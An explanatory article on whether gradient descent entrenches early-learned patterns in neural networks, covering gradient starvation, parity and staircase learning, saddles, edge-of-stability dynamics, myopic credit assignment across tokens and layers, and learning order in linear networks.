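# Myopic selection in gradient-based training: how early patterns in a neural network persist, and when they are replaced

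## Gradient descent, internal patterns and the argument for entrenchment

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train the network, a computer feeds it examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. The standard procedure for changing the weights is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a variant of gradient descent, which dates back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1847. Optimisers now in common use, such as Adam, are refinements of gradient descent.

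In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. An internal pattern that appears early in training and is still there at the end may therefore have lasted because it was good or because it came first. Coming first might be enough because the update rule is myopic, meaning that it depends only on how the error changes near the current weights and not on the effect on later training. The argument concerns passive persistence and does not require a network to resist change or act to preserve itself.

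### One step of training

The loss is the number that training tries to lower; it measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. The gradient, written ∇L, is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, at the current weights. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. With w for the weights, the SGD update is

w ← w − η∇L(w)

In a simple example, a model has a single weight w and predicts wx for an input x. The training data hold one example, with input x = 2 and correct answer y = 6, so the best weight is 3. Training starts at w = 1. The prediction is 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss is 2(wx − y)x, which is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. A negative slope means that raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 and the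 loss is 5.76. The next slope is −9.6, so the next step is only 0.48, which brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07.

The steps shrink because the error is a factor in the slope. A weight stops moving once the error that drives it is gone, no matter what removed it. The slope is also a reliable guide to the loss only near the weight's current value. With a learning rate of 0.3, the same first slope would move the weight to 5.8, well past the best value, and the loss would rise to 31.36.

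In a real network the loss is an average over a very large set of examples, and calculating its exact slope at every step would take too much compute. SGD instead estimates the slope from a small random batch, which is why it is called "stochastic". Adam and similar methods add running averages of recent gradients, so each update also depends on earlier steps, but it still involves no prediction of later ones.

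### What forms inside the network

"Pattern" here means anything a network has learned internally. The more specific terms come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

A feature is a property of the input that a network can compute and use. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classification network. These units respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out one computation. In InceptionV1, for example, units that detect wheels and windows feed into a unit that detects cars, and these units and the weights connecting them form a circuit.

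Researchers use "feature" to mean different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several meanings, including a single neuron, a direction in the space of a layer's activity (a weighted combination of neurons) and a component of a circuit. The difference matters because one neuron may respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) counts the superposition hypothesis among the field's core concepts. According to this hypothesis, networks hold more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping combinations. If this is right, an early pattern need not have neurons of its own, and removing it may disturb other features that share the same neurons. This vocabulary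 is somewhat provisional. Olah and colleagues called their own claims speculative and reported that the field was divided over whether networks consist of meaningful features at all.

A representation is the activity of a network's internal units in response to an input. Given a photograph of a cow, a layer of 512 units produces a list of 512 numbers. A different input produces a different list, even though the network's weights change only during training.

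A heuristic is a rule that works in a limited set of cases without computing the general solution. For example, InceptionV1 contains detectors for places with fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other. These seem to help the network find object boundaries, especially where the background is out of focus. The same rule would presumably help less in a picture that is sharp throughout.

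A shortcut predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. A common example is a network that labels an image "cow" when it detects grass, because the cows in its training photographs stand on grass. It fails to recognise a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) also gives a simpler example, in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network can get the right answer from shape, from location, or from the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People would call shape the intended rule, but all three rules fit the training images equally well.

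### Selection without a population

People often say that training "selects" patterns. Here this means only that SGD strengthens the weights that lower the loss and weakens those that raise it, so a pattern that lowers the loss grows. Ordinary training involves a single network, which has no offspring and does not compete with other networks for survival.

Whether this counts as selection is disputed. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. It requires only that a system's properties vary, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state resembles the recent ones. SGD fits this definition because weights far from their best values have large gradients and soon change again, while weights near their best values have small gradients and stay. One objection is that variation in evolution is random,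 whereas the gradient steers every change. Arthur replies that selective breeding also steers variation, and that counting such cases as selection does little harm. That seems a fair use of the word, though SGD goes further than a breeder does, because it has no stage at which variants arise and a filter then discards some of them. A weight's persistence also doesn't prove that it is near its best value, since its gradient can also be small when another part of the network has already removed the error.

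Evolution, like SGD, does not plan ahead. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023), by Kucharavy and colleagues, turns a model from population genetics into a class of evolutionary algorithms and shows that these become equivalent to SGD in a limit. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) accepts the result but notes that it covers only basic SGD, not Adam or other methods that rescale the gradient. The difference that matters for entrenchment is that evolution acts on a population. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) makes this point about one evolutionary training method, which optimises a population of networks, whereas SGD optimises a single set of weights. A population can carry a differently organised variant in small numbers until circumstances favour it, but a single training run has only one network, so a better organisation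 has to be reachable from that network's current weights.

Arthur illustrates reachability with a word game in which the player turns HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed along the way, a route always exists. If every intermediate string must be a real word, the player has to find a route such as HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, and for other pairs of words the route may be very long or may not exist. SGD is closer to the strict game, since it generally moves through states that are each at least about as good as the last. It is not quite as strict, because random batches allow some steps that increase the loss.

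Developers do select among whole networks. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) separates the inner loop of gradient steps from an outer loop in which developers train networks with different settings and see which does best. The outer loop can discard a run that has settled into a bad pattern, provided the developers' tests reveal the pattern.

### What counts as entrenchment

Entrenchment is the persistence of an early pattern through further training, although a better alternative exists that the network could represent. To apply the definition to a particular pattern at a particular point in training, one has to establish four things:

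1. The pattern formed early, at a point that an observer can date.
2. The network still uses it: if someone removes the pattern, the outputs change.
3. Some other setting of the same network's weights would do the task without it.
4. That other setting is better on a measure that the observer has named beforehand.

The last condition needs the most care because the verdict can depend on the measure, which might be the training loss, the loss under changed conditions, or the loss the network could reach with much longer training. A grass detector that fits every training photograph matches a cow detector on the training loss but does worse on photographs of cows on a beach. Whether a pattern counts as entrenched also depends on how much further training is considered. A pattern may survive ten thousand more steps and disappear in the next ten thousand, and training often ends before anyone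 finds out.

Entrenchment is a property of a single pattern, whereas a local minimum is a point where no small change to the network's weights lowers the loss. An entrenched pattern may persist while the rest of the network improves and the loss keeps falling. A shortcut may also be entrenched in a network that is not stuck in a poor local minimum. If the shortcut fits the training data perfectly, the network may have reached the lowest possible training loss, but the shortcut may still be entrenched in the sense that it would persist if conditions changed.

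Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" only for rules that work on the training examples but fail on fresh examples from the same source. Shortcuts also work on those fresh examples and fail only when the source changes. The usual check for overfitting, testing on a held-out portion of the same data, will therefore not reveal an entrenched shortcut. Overfitting can also begin early or late in training.

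Some patterns last because nothing better is available. If curve detectors form early and remain to the end of training, and no other arrangement of the same network would perform better, they are persistent but not entrenched. Persistence alone is therefore never enough evidence of entrenchment. Researchers also have to show that a better arrangement exists, which is usually the hard part.

Entrenchment also differs from path dependence, which means that the final network depends on the order and details of training. If every run learned the same grass detector and kept it, the detector would be entrenched without any path dependence.

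### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting entrenchment runs as follows.

1. An update uses only local information, the slope of the loss at the current weights.
2. Patterns differ in how fast they lower the loss, so some form before others.
3. A pattern that fits the data weakens the training signal for its rivals.
4. Later learning builds on early patterns, which gain a large share of the representation and become costly to remove.
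5. The loss does not reward agreement among patterns beyond the training data.

Therefore early patterns can persist whatever their long-run merit.

The argument concludes only that early patterns can become entrenched. This makes a pattern's survival to the end of training weak evidence of its merit, though many early patterns are surely good.

Myopia alone does not entrench early patterns. SGD is myopic in the one-weight model above too, but the loss there is a simple bowl, so with small enough steps SGD ends at w = 3 from any starting point. Early patterns leave a trace only if something holds them in place, so the argument for entrenchment relies mostly on the weakened signal for rivals and the rise in loss when an established pattern is removed. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), lists mechanisms on both sides.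 Early features may remove the gradient that would have built their rivals, and some useful structures consist of parts that are useless on their own. On the other side, late-forming circuits may wipe out early ones, and a network with very many weights may have many low-loss paths between solutions that look quite different. The essay mostly leaves open which side prevails.

Each update in plain SGD uses only local information, because the update formula contains nothing else. The argument infers from this that a whole training run does not select for long-run merit, and that inference could be false. It would be evidence against the inference if SGD, over many noisy steps, reliably ended up with the organisation that made later learning easier, even where another lowered the loss just as fast.

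A rule that answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on illustrates the differences in speed. If all four settings are equally common, either switch alone predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so a detector for one switch doesn't lower the loss until the rest of the rule is in place. A cruder cue that is right 80 per cent of the time lowers it immediately. The premise would be doubtful if general solutions were typically learned as early as crude ones, or if the order in which patterns were learned had nothing to do with how steeply each one lowers the loss.

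Researchers call the weakening of rivals gradient starvation. It follows in outline from the one-weight model, where the steps shrink as the error approaches zero. How much it matters depends on which examples the early pattern still gets wrong. A grass detector that classifies 95 of 100 cow photographs correctly leaves five that require another feature. If the gradient for the rival feature stayed as strong as before, the premise would fail. If those five photographs were enough to build the rival in a reasonable time, the early pattern would only delay it.

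The fourth premise combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. A pattern might occupy much of the representation and still be easy to replace, or occupy very little and be indispensable. The structure of known circuits gives some reason to expect later patterns to depend on earlier ones. In InceptionV1, the detectors for circles and spirals take their input from the curve detectors, so removing the curve detectors would damage them. But the circle and spiral detectors are later only in that they lie deeper in the network, which does not establish that they formed later in training. Evidence against the premise would be early patterns that training discards with little increase in loss, or a late circuit that replaces many early ones because it handles more cases with fewer weights. Grokking, a late jump in performance on unseen data, is the best-known candidate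 for this kind of replacement.

The loss does not determine whether a network's patterns agree beyond the training data, as the stars and moons example shows. A network could contain both a location rule and a shape rule that agree on every training image. They would conflict on an image with a star in a moon's corner, but training included no such image, so the loss did not settle which rule should give way. To find coherence that the data did not force, one would look for patterns that agree in situations training never scored. Such agreement could arise indirectly. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, may favor one shared rule over several separate ones. The network's design can also exclude a conflicting rule altogether. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the location shortcut is open to a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every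 unit in the layer before, but not to a convolutional one, which applies the same detectors at every position in the image.

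## What a single gradient step can and cannot detect

The first premise follows from the formula for plain SGD, but the argument for entrenchment also depends on how much information the gradient contains. If the gradient contains some information about computations that reduce the loss only when complete, a myopic rule may still find those computations, and cruder early patterns lose some of their advantage.

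### The slope and what it leaves out

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its slope there, its curvature and so on. If a step changes the weights w by a small amount Δ, then

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀH(w)Δ

The first-order term, ∇L(w)·Δ, multiplies each weight's slope by the distance that weight moves and adds up the results. The second-order term contains the Hessian, H, a matrix of how much each slope changes as each weight moves. An SGD step sets Δ = −η∇L(w), which points in the direction that reduces the first-order term fastest, and does not use H.

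Both terms appear in the one-weight model from the previous section, where the curvature is 8. For the first step, which moved the weight by 0.8, the first-order term predicts that the loss will fall by 12.8. The second-order term adds back ½ × 8 × 0.8² = 2.56, so the loss falls by 10.24. For the step with a learning rate of 0.3, the first-order term predicts a fall of 76.8, but the second-order term adds back 92.16, so the loss rises.

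The first-order term has one entry per weight, which gives the effect of moving that weight while the others stay fixed. Interactions between two weights first appear in the Hessian, and interactions among three first appear in the third-order term. A gradient step therefore strengthens part of a mechanism only to the extent that this part lowers the loss given the current state of the rest of the network.

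Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, used the first-order term to measure which weights lower the loss in practice. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each weight's movement by the slope of the training-set loss with respect to that weight, and measures the slope at further points along the step to correct for curvature. These products add up to the total change in loss, with a cumulative error below 1 per cent. They applied the method to four small image classifiers. In an average iteration, between 50.2 and 57.8 per cent of the weights that had any effect moved in a direction that lowered the loss, depending on the network and optimiser. For ResNet-20, a network trained on small photographs, the figure under SGD was 50.7 per cent.

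The set of weights that lowered the loss changed during training. A typical weight lowered the loss in about half of the iterations and raised it in the rest, and the ResNet's weights reversed direction every 6.7 iterations on average. Its first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values resulted in a lower final training loss.

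Lan and colleagues list several causes of the harmful movements: unrepresentative batches, momentum (which keeps a weight moving in the direction of earlier steps), and steps too large for the curvature. It would be a mistake to treat these movements as investments in later learning. But the result is evidence against the idea that every step strengthens the useful weights and weakens the others. SGD lowers the loss through the combined effect of all the we movements, and helpful movements only slightly outnumber harmful ones. It is unclear how far the percentages carry over to much larger networks, since the method needs gradients over the entire training set and is slow.

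### Parity, where the parts pay only jointly

Slopes are least informative when no part of a computation is useful alone. The two-switch rule in the previous section is a small example, since it computes the parity of two bits. For three bits, each written as +1 or −1, the parity is their product, y = x₁x₂x₃.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁x₂ | y = x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
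| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The bit x₁ matches the answer y in four of the eight rows, no better than guessing, and so does the product x₁x₂. No rule based only on x₁ and x₂ can do better, because for each setting of those two bits, y is +1 for one value of x₃ and −1 for the other. Both x₁ and x₁x₂ have zero correlation with y, since x₁y equals x₂x₃ and x₁x₂y equals x₃, and each of these averages zero over the table. Among products of the bits, only the full product x₁x₂x₃ correlates with y.

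A model built for this task multiplies three factors, ax₁, bx₂ and cx₃, where a, b and c are weights. If the loss is minus the output times the correct answer, it equals −abc, and its slope with respect to a is −bc. When b and c are zero, this slope is zero and no update changes a, however useful a would be in combination with the other weights. When all three weights are 0.1, the slope is −0.01, so a gradient step increases a slightly, which lowers the loss.

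From there the weights grow together. If we measure training time as the learning rate times the number of steps, and the steps are very small, the weights take 5 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.2, another 3 to reach 0.5, and 1 more to reach 1. Over the same intervals, the product abc grows from 0.001 to 0.008, then to 0.125, then to 1. The weights grow throughout, but abc doesn't exceed 0.01 until more than half of the training time has passed.

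This model is artificially easy because its only inputs are the relevant bits, and it multiplies them by design. In the sparse parity problem, a network receives n random bits and must find which k of them determine the answer. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of two to four bits among 10, 20 or 30. Fifteen configurations, from ordinary two-layer networks to single neurons with unusual activation functions, solved every size within 100,000 steps, meaning that they reached perfect accuracy in at least a fifth of 25 trials for at least one learning rate. A small transformer and two networks barely wide enough for the task succeeded too, but only with batches of 16 or more.

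The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. Theoretical lower bounds for a broad class of algorithms that learn from noisy averages, including gradient methods, grow in the same way, so SGD is fairly close to the best such an algorithm could do. That number is manageable when k is two or three bits but soon becomes prohibitive as k rises.

### Progress before the loss moves

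On most of these parity problems, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that SGD is not just searching at random until it finds the answer. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different batches finished at similar times. During the flat period, the weights also moved steadily away from their starting values, in a different pattern from when the network was trained on noise.

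The slopes can show which bits are relevant even though no single bit correlates with the answer. A common type of neuron outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If all its weights start at 1, the neuron is active only when most of the bits are +1. Within that half of the inputs, the bits are no longer independent, so the slope for each relevant bit's weight carries some information about the answer. When the answer is the parity of two of five bits and the loss is the same kind as above, the slope is −0.1875 for each relevant weight and +0.0625 for each of the other three. The first step therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the irrelevant ones, although this neuron could not compute the parity by itself.

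For such a neuron, the gap between relevant and irrelevant slopes shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of input bits and k is the number of bits in the parity. Detecting the gap takes around n^(k−1) examples. With about 100 input bits and constants ignored, that is 100 examples for a parity of two bits, a million for four and ten billion for six. Barak and colleagues also prove that, for one idealised architecture with many inputs, the error is 49 per cent or more for nearly all of the time before convergence.

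Parity is therefore a counterexample to a strong version of the premise, that a slope contains no information about a computation until the computation works. But the signal is stronger for a cruder pattern that lowers the loss at once. Its slope is large from the beginning, and it can form while the joint computation is still too weak to affect the output.

### When the data reward partial progress

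Whether SGD can assemble a complex computation in reasonable time depends a great deal on whether the data reward the intermediate stages. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that both depend on four bits hidden among d. One is the product z₁z₂z₃z₄. The other is a "staircase":

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The staircase includes the same four-way product, but z₁ alone correlates with the answer, so the network learns z₁ first. It then needs only one new bit to learn z₁z₂, and it learns the remaining terms in the same way, adding one bit at a time. With d input bits, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the network needs about d steps to learn the staircase and about d³ to learn the product alone. For 100 input bits, that is 100 steps versus a million.

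Abbe and colleagues measure this more generally with the leap of a target. A target can be written as a sum of products, in any order. In a given order, each product adds some number of bits that earlier products did not use. The leap is the largest of these numbers, in the order that makes the largest as small as possible. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ adds one bit, then two, then four, and no other order does better, so its leap is 4. Their main conjecture is that SGD needs about d steps for a leap of one or two, and about d^(leap − 1) steps for anything larger.

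A network can therefore learn a target much faster if the target includes an intermediate stage. With d inputs, a product of six bits takes about d⁵ steps to learn on its own, but only about d² if the target also includes the product of the first three. In a simulation with 100 inputs, a network learned products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits one after another, and the loss plateaued in between.

The conjecture remains unproved in general. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, a restricted class of targets and a modified form of SGD that trains the layers separately. Their proof of stage-by-stage learning covers only leaps that increase as training proceeds. It also assumes that each example is used only once, whereas many real training runs reuse data.

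Induction heads in transformer language models are a more natural case of cooperating parts. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it as before. It relies on a component in an earlier layer that records, at each word, which word came before. Transformers with two or more layers regularly learn both, although the induction head cannot work without the earlier component.

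Building an induction head may not be especially hard for SGD, for two reasons. If the leap conjecture is any guide, learning two missing parts takes roughly no more training than learning one. The record of the previous word is also probably useful on its own, since the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone. The circuit would then be a short staircase. Induction heads are therefore good evidence that SGD can build cooperating parts, but weak evidence that it can build a circuit with six parts, none of which lowers the loss until the others are present.

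### Local minima and saddles

Gradient descent seldom seems to stop at poor local minima in large networks, so the argument for entrenchment probably can't simply rely on them. Many points with zero slope are saddles, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as it does at a = b = c = 0 in the three-factor model above. A network with millions of weights has millions of independent directions, so few points with zero slope and a high loss are likely to be minima. This reasoning is heuristic, because the curvatures in different directions are not independent of each other, but it is consistent with how easily large networks reach a very low training loss.

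In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated curvature while training language models of up to 787 million parameters. They always found directions of negative curvature, in which the loss bends downward, so the networks were not at local minima. The networks may not have been at saddle points either, since the gradient may have been far from zero.

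The negative curvature was weak, generally less than a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature, so escaping a saddle is slow. Near a saddle, each step multiplies a displacement along a direction of negative curvature by 1 + η|λ|, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. If η|λ| is 0.001, the displacement takes about 6,900 steps to grow a thousandfold. The flat stretches in the simulation by Abbe and colleagues are periods spent near saddles. Because poor local minima are scarce, training is less likely to get stuck permanently, but it can still be delayed for a long time, and a network whose training ends during a delay keeps whatever patterns it has.

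### Sensitivity to curvature

Curvature affects the path of SGD because the steps have a finite size, although it plays no part in the choice of each step's direction. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) describes this effect for gradient descent with small steps. The weights follow the slope of a modified loss more closely than the slope of the original. The modified loss adds η/4 times the squared length of the gradient, which penalises regions with steep slopes. In the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.05, one step leaves 60 per cent of the distance to the best weight. Moving continuously down the original loss for the equivalent time would leave 67 per cent, and moving down the modified loss would leave 62 per cent.

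*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives a similar penalty for SGD from the squared gradients of individual batches, so disagreement among the batches adds to the penalty. In one experiment that added the penalty to the loss explicitly, strengthening it raised test accuracy up to a point and then lowered it, much as raising the learning rate did. The best penalty strength equaled the best learning rate, and large learning rates helped less once the penalty was present.

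These approximations become inaccurate at larger steps. In the one-weight model, the weight overshoots further each time if the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The curvature there is 8, so this happens at any learning rate above 0.25. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that, when each step uses the full training set, the largest curvature (the sharpness) usually rises to about 2/η and stays near it. The loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods.

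Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why training doesn't then diverge. Suppose the weights swing around an average position w̄, with displacement x along the sharpest direction u. If S is the sharpness at w̄, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term changes sign with the swings and averages out. Because x² is never negative, the last term remains, so each step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings shrink. Cohen and colleagues call the averaged path the central flow. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached its limit of 200 at around step 2,900. The central flow tracked the rest of the run closely, while a path that followed the loss alone drifted away.

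The derivation of the central flow was informal, but later work has given it stronger support. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the flow as a formal limit of gradient descent in one regime. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) describes it as ordinary descent confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. On this view, the learning rate η limits where on the loss surface training can stay for long.

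According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), a per-batch measure of sharpness levels off at 2/η in SGD without momentum. With small batches and momentum β, the limit falls to 2(1−β)/η, a tenth as high at the common value β = 0.9. In language-model training, Cai and colleagues found the edge of stability often but not always. It disappeared when the batches were too small or when the learning rate became small enough, as usually happens late in training.

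The edge of stability also affects which examples a network learns. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks. When the network reached the edge, they split the run into two branches and halved the learning rate in one, which moved that branch away from the edge for a while. The branch that stayed at the edge made faster progress on mislabelled images and on images the experimenters had shifted far from the class average, but slower progress on typical and borderline images. A group of examples benefited only if its gradients lined up with the sharpest direction and did not fade during training. The trade-off also appeared with other architectures and optimisers, but it weakened as the number of classes grew.

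An update thus responds to the curvature of the loss nearby as well as its slope. Curvature is still local information, so the first premise holds if "local" is taken to include it. These findings count more strongly against the inference that training as a whole never favours what helps later learning. Cohen and colleagues show that adaptive optimisers, such as Adam, drift towards regions of lower curvature, where they can take larger steps. A purely local rule can therefore benefit later training. The benefit is limited, because a flatter region allows faster movement but does not necessarily contain a better arrangement of patterns.

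### Credit across tokens and layers

Researchers also use the word "myopic" when studying a different question, whether one part of a network's computation prepares for another. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates gradients, works backwards from the loss through every operation that contributed to it. The gradient therefore accounts for how a weight in the first layer affects the last layer and, in a language model, how the processing of one token (a word or piece of a word) affects the prediction of later tokens. But the gradient at step 1,000 of training doesn't account for the loss at step 2,000. A network can thus learn to prepare for the end of a sentence even though the rule that trains it is myopic.

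*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tests how much language models rely on the gradient that earlier positions receive from later predictions. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses at all its positions, so ordinary training adjusts the processing at each position to improve the prediction there and every later prediction that uses it. The paper's "myopic training" removes the gradient from later predictions and keeps the rest.

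They first built an artificial task that required preparation. The correct answer at each position was usually the current number, but occasionally it was a sum of sine functions of the previous ten numbers. A small transformer could compute this sum only if it calculated and stored the sine of each number as it arrived. When the sum appeared in 10 per cent of positions, the scaled loss was 0.016 with ordinary training and 0.97 with myopic training. Always answering zero would have scored 1.26. Ordinary training still worked when the sum appeared in only 1 per cent of positions and about nine in ten stored values were never needed.

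Natural language requires much less of this. With the architecture of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, the loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version with no access to earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Features that help with the next token evidently help with later ones too. The gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size in tests of up to 2.8 billion parameters, though these began from models that had already undergone ordinary training. An induction head would presumably be easier to learn with credit across tokens, since its copying component reads a record that its earlier component made at a previous word.

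Stopping gradients from passing between groups of layers also modestly raises a model's loss on ordinary text. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) divided language models into blocks of layers and trained each block to predict the next token through its own temporary output head. No gradient passed from one block to another. At 125 million parameters, the loss was 2.771 with ordinary training. With block-wise training and the simplest output heads, it was 0.046 higher for two blocks and 0.132 higher for four.

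In the four-block models, the first block did almost as well as the whole network. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia". Each block learned what helped its own prediction and did little to prepare features for the blocks above. Better output heads reduced the damage. In the four-block model with 400 million parameters, also training the first block to predict the token after next cut the excess loss from 0.075 to 0.062. Giving all the non-final blocks this extra task raised the excess loss to 0.086, perhaps because the deeper blocks had too few layers above them to use the information. Each configuration had only one run, but the differences at this size are well above the measured variation between runs.

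Greedy training can hurt performance much more when the parts of a computation reduce the loss only in combination. Barak and colleagues describe a deep network that learns parity almost perfectly with ordinary training but does no better than guessing when trained greedily, one layer at a time. Computing part of the parity doesn't reduce a lower layer's own loss, so the layer can learn that part only from a training signal passed back from the layers above.

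## Why some patterns are learned before others

Parity is an extreme case. Most useful patterns lower the loss a little from the start and differ mainly in how fast they grow. The second premise holds only if these differences are large enough to put some patterns well ahead of others. Researchers can check this in a two-layer linear network, one of the few networks whose training they can work out exactly.

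### Learning speed in a linear network

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies networks with a hidden layer but no activation function, so each layer only forms weighted sums. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently.

A linear task splits into components, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. The strength of the link in the data is s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the initial weights are small and keep the components apart in the hidden layer, each component learns independently of the rest. For a single component, a is the weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer and b is the weight from there to the output pattern. The network's version of the link has strength u = ab, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². With very small steps,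 the weights follow

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is again the learning rate times the number of steps. If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² and b² both equal u, and the product rule gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is the remaining error, as in the one-weight model. The factor u slows the start, as in the three-factor model for parity, so a component that is barely present barely grows. Starting from u₀, a component reaches half its target at time

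ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

With u₀ = 0.001, this is about 1.33 for a component with s = 3 and 3.45 for one with s = 1.

| Time | Strong component (s = 3) | Weak component (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

At time 2 the strong component is almost complete and the weak one has reached 5 per cent of its target. Smaller initial weights widen the gap. If u₀ is one millionth, the strong component reaches half strength at time 2.49 and the weak one at 6.91, and between times 3.5 and 5 the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.48.

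The hidden layer causes this ordering. Without it, a single weight w would follow dw/dt = s − w and reach half its target at time 0.69, whatever the value of s.

Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on 32 items arranged in a branching tree of categories. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, even though their components interacted. A network with a nonlinear activation function, tanh, also came close to the curves, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the task.

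The linear network supports the second premise but not the conclusion. The equation for the weak component contains no term for the strong one, so the early pattern does not impede the later one. The loss also has no poor local minima. The weak component stays unlearned only if training stops too soon or if the hidden layer has fewer units than the task has components. In the latter case, the network learns the strongest components, which is the best it could do at that size.

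### From one saddle to the next

A network with small initial weights starts near a saddle, the point where all the weights are zero. It is near a second saddle when it has learned the strong component but the weak one is still close to zero. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) argue in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that many kinds of network learn this way.

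One explanation starts from the fact that a wide network contains the stationary points of every narrower one. Suppose a network with one hidden unit is at a point where all its slopes are zero. Replacing that unit with two copies that split its output weight between them changes neither the network's output nor the zero slopes. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time. During a plateau it stays near a solution that a narrower network could express, and the jump that follows brings one or a few more units into use.

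A pattern is "simple" here if a network can express it with few units. In a linear network, a simple pattern has few components. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative sums, it is a function with few kinks. In an attention model, it needs few attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens.

The order in which patterns are learned can come from the data, as in the linear network, or from the initial weights, as Zhang and colleagues found in a simplified form of attention. The equation dv/dt = v² roughly illustrates how initial weights can set the order. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first is about 11 per cent larger, but by time 99 it has reached 1 while the second has reached only 0.083, which makes it about twelve times as large.

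The two causes respond differently to changes. When Zhang and colleagues made all the components equally strong, the linear network had no plateaus after the first, while the attention model's plateaus only became shorter. Adding heads also shortened the attention model's plateaus, because the heads' starting values then lie closer together, but adding units to the linear network made little difference. Which head learns first therefore depends partly on chance, but this does not mean that the function it learns does too.

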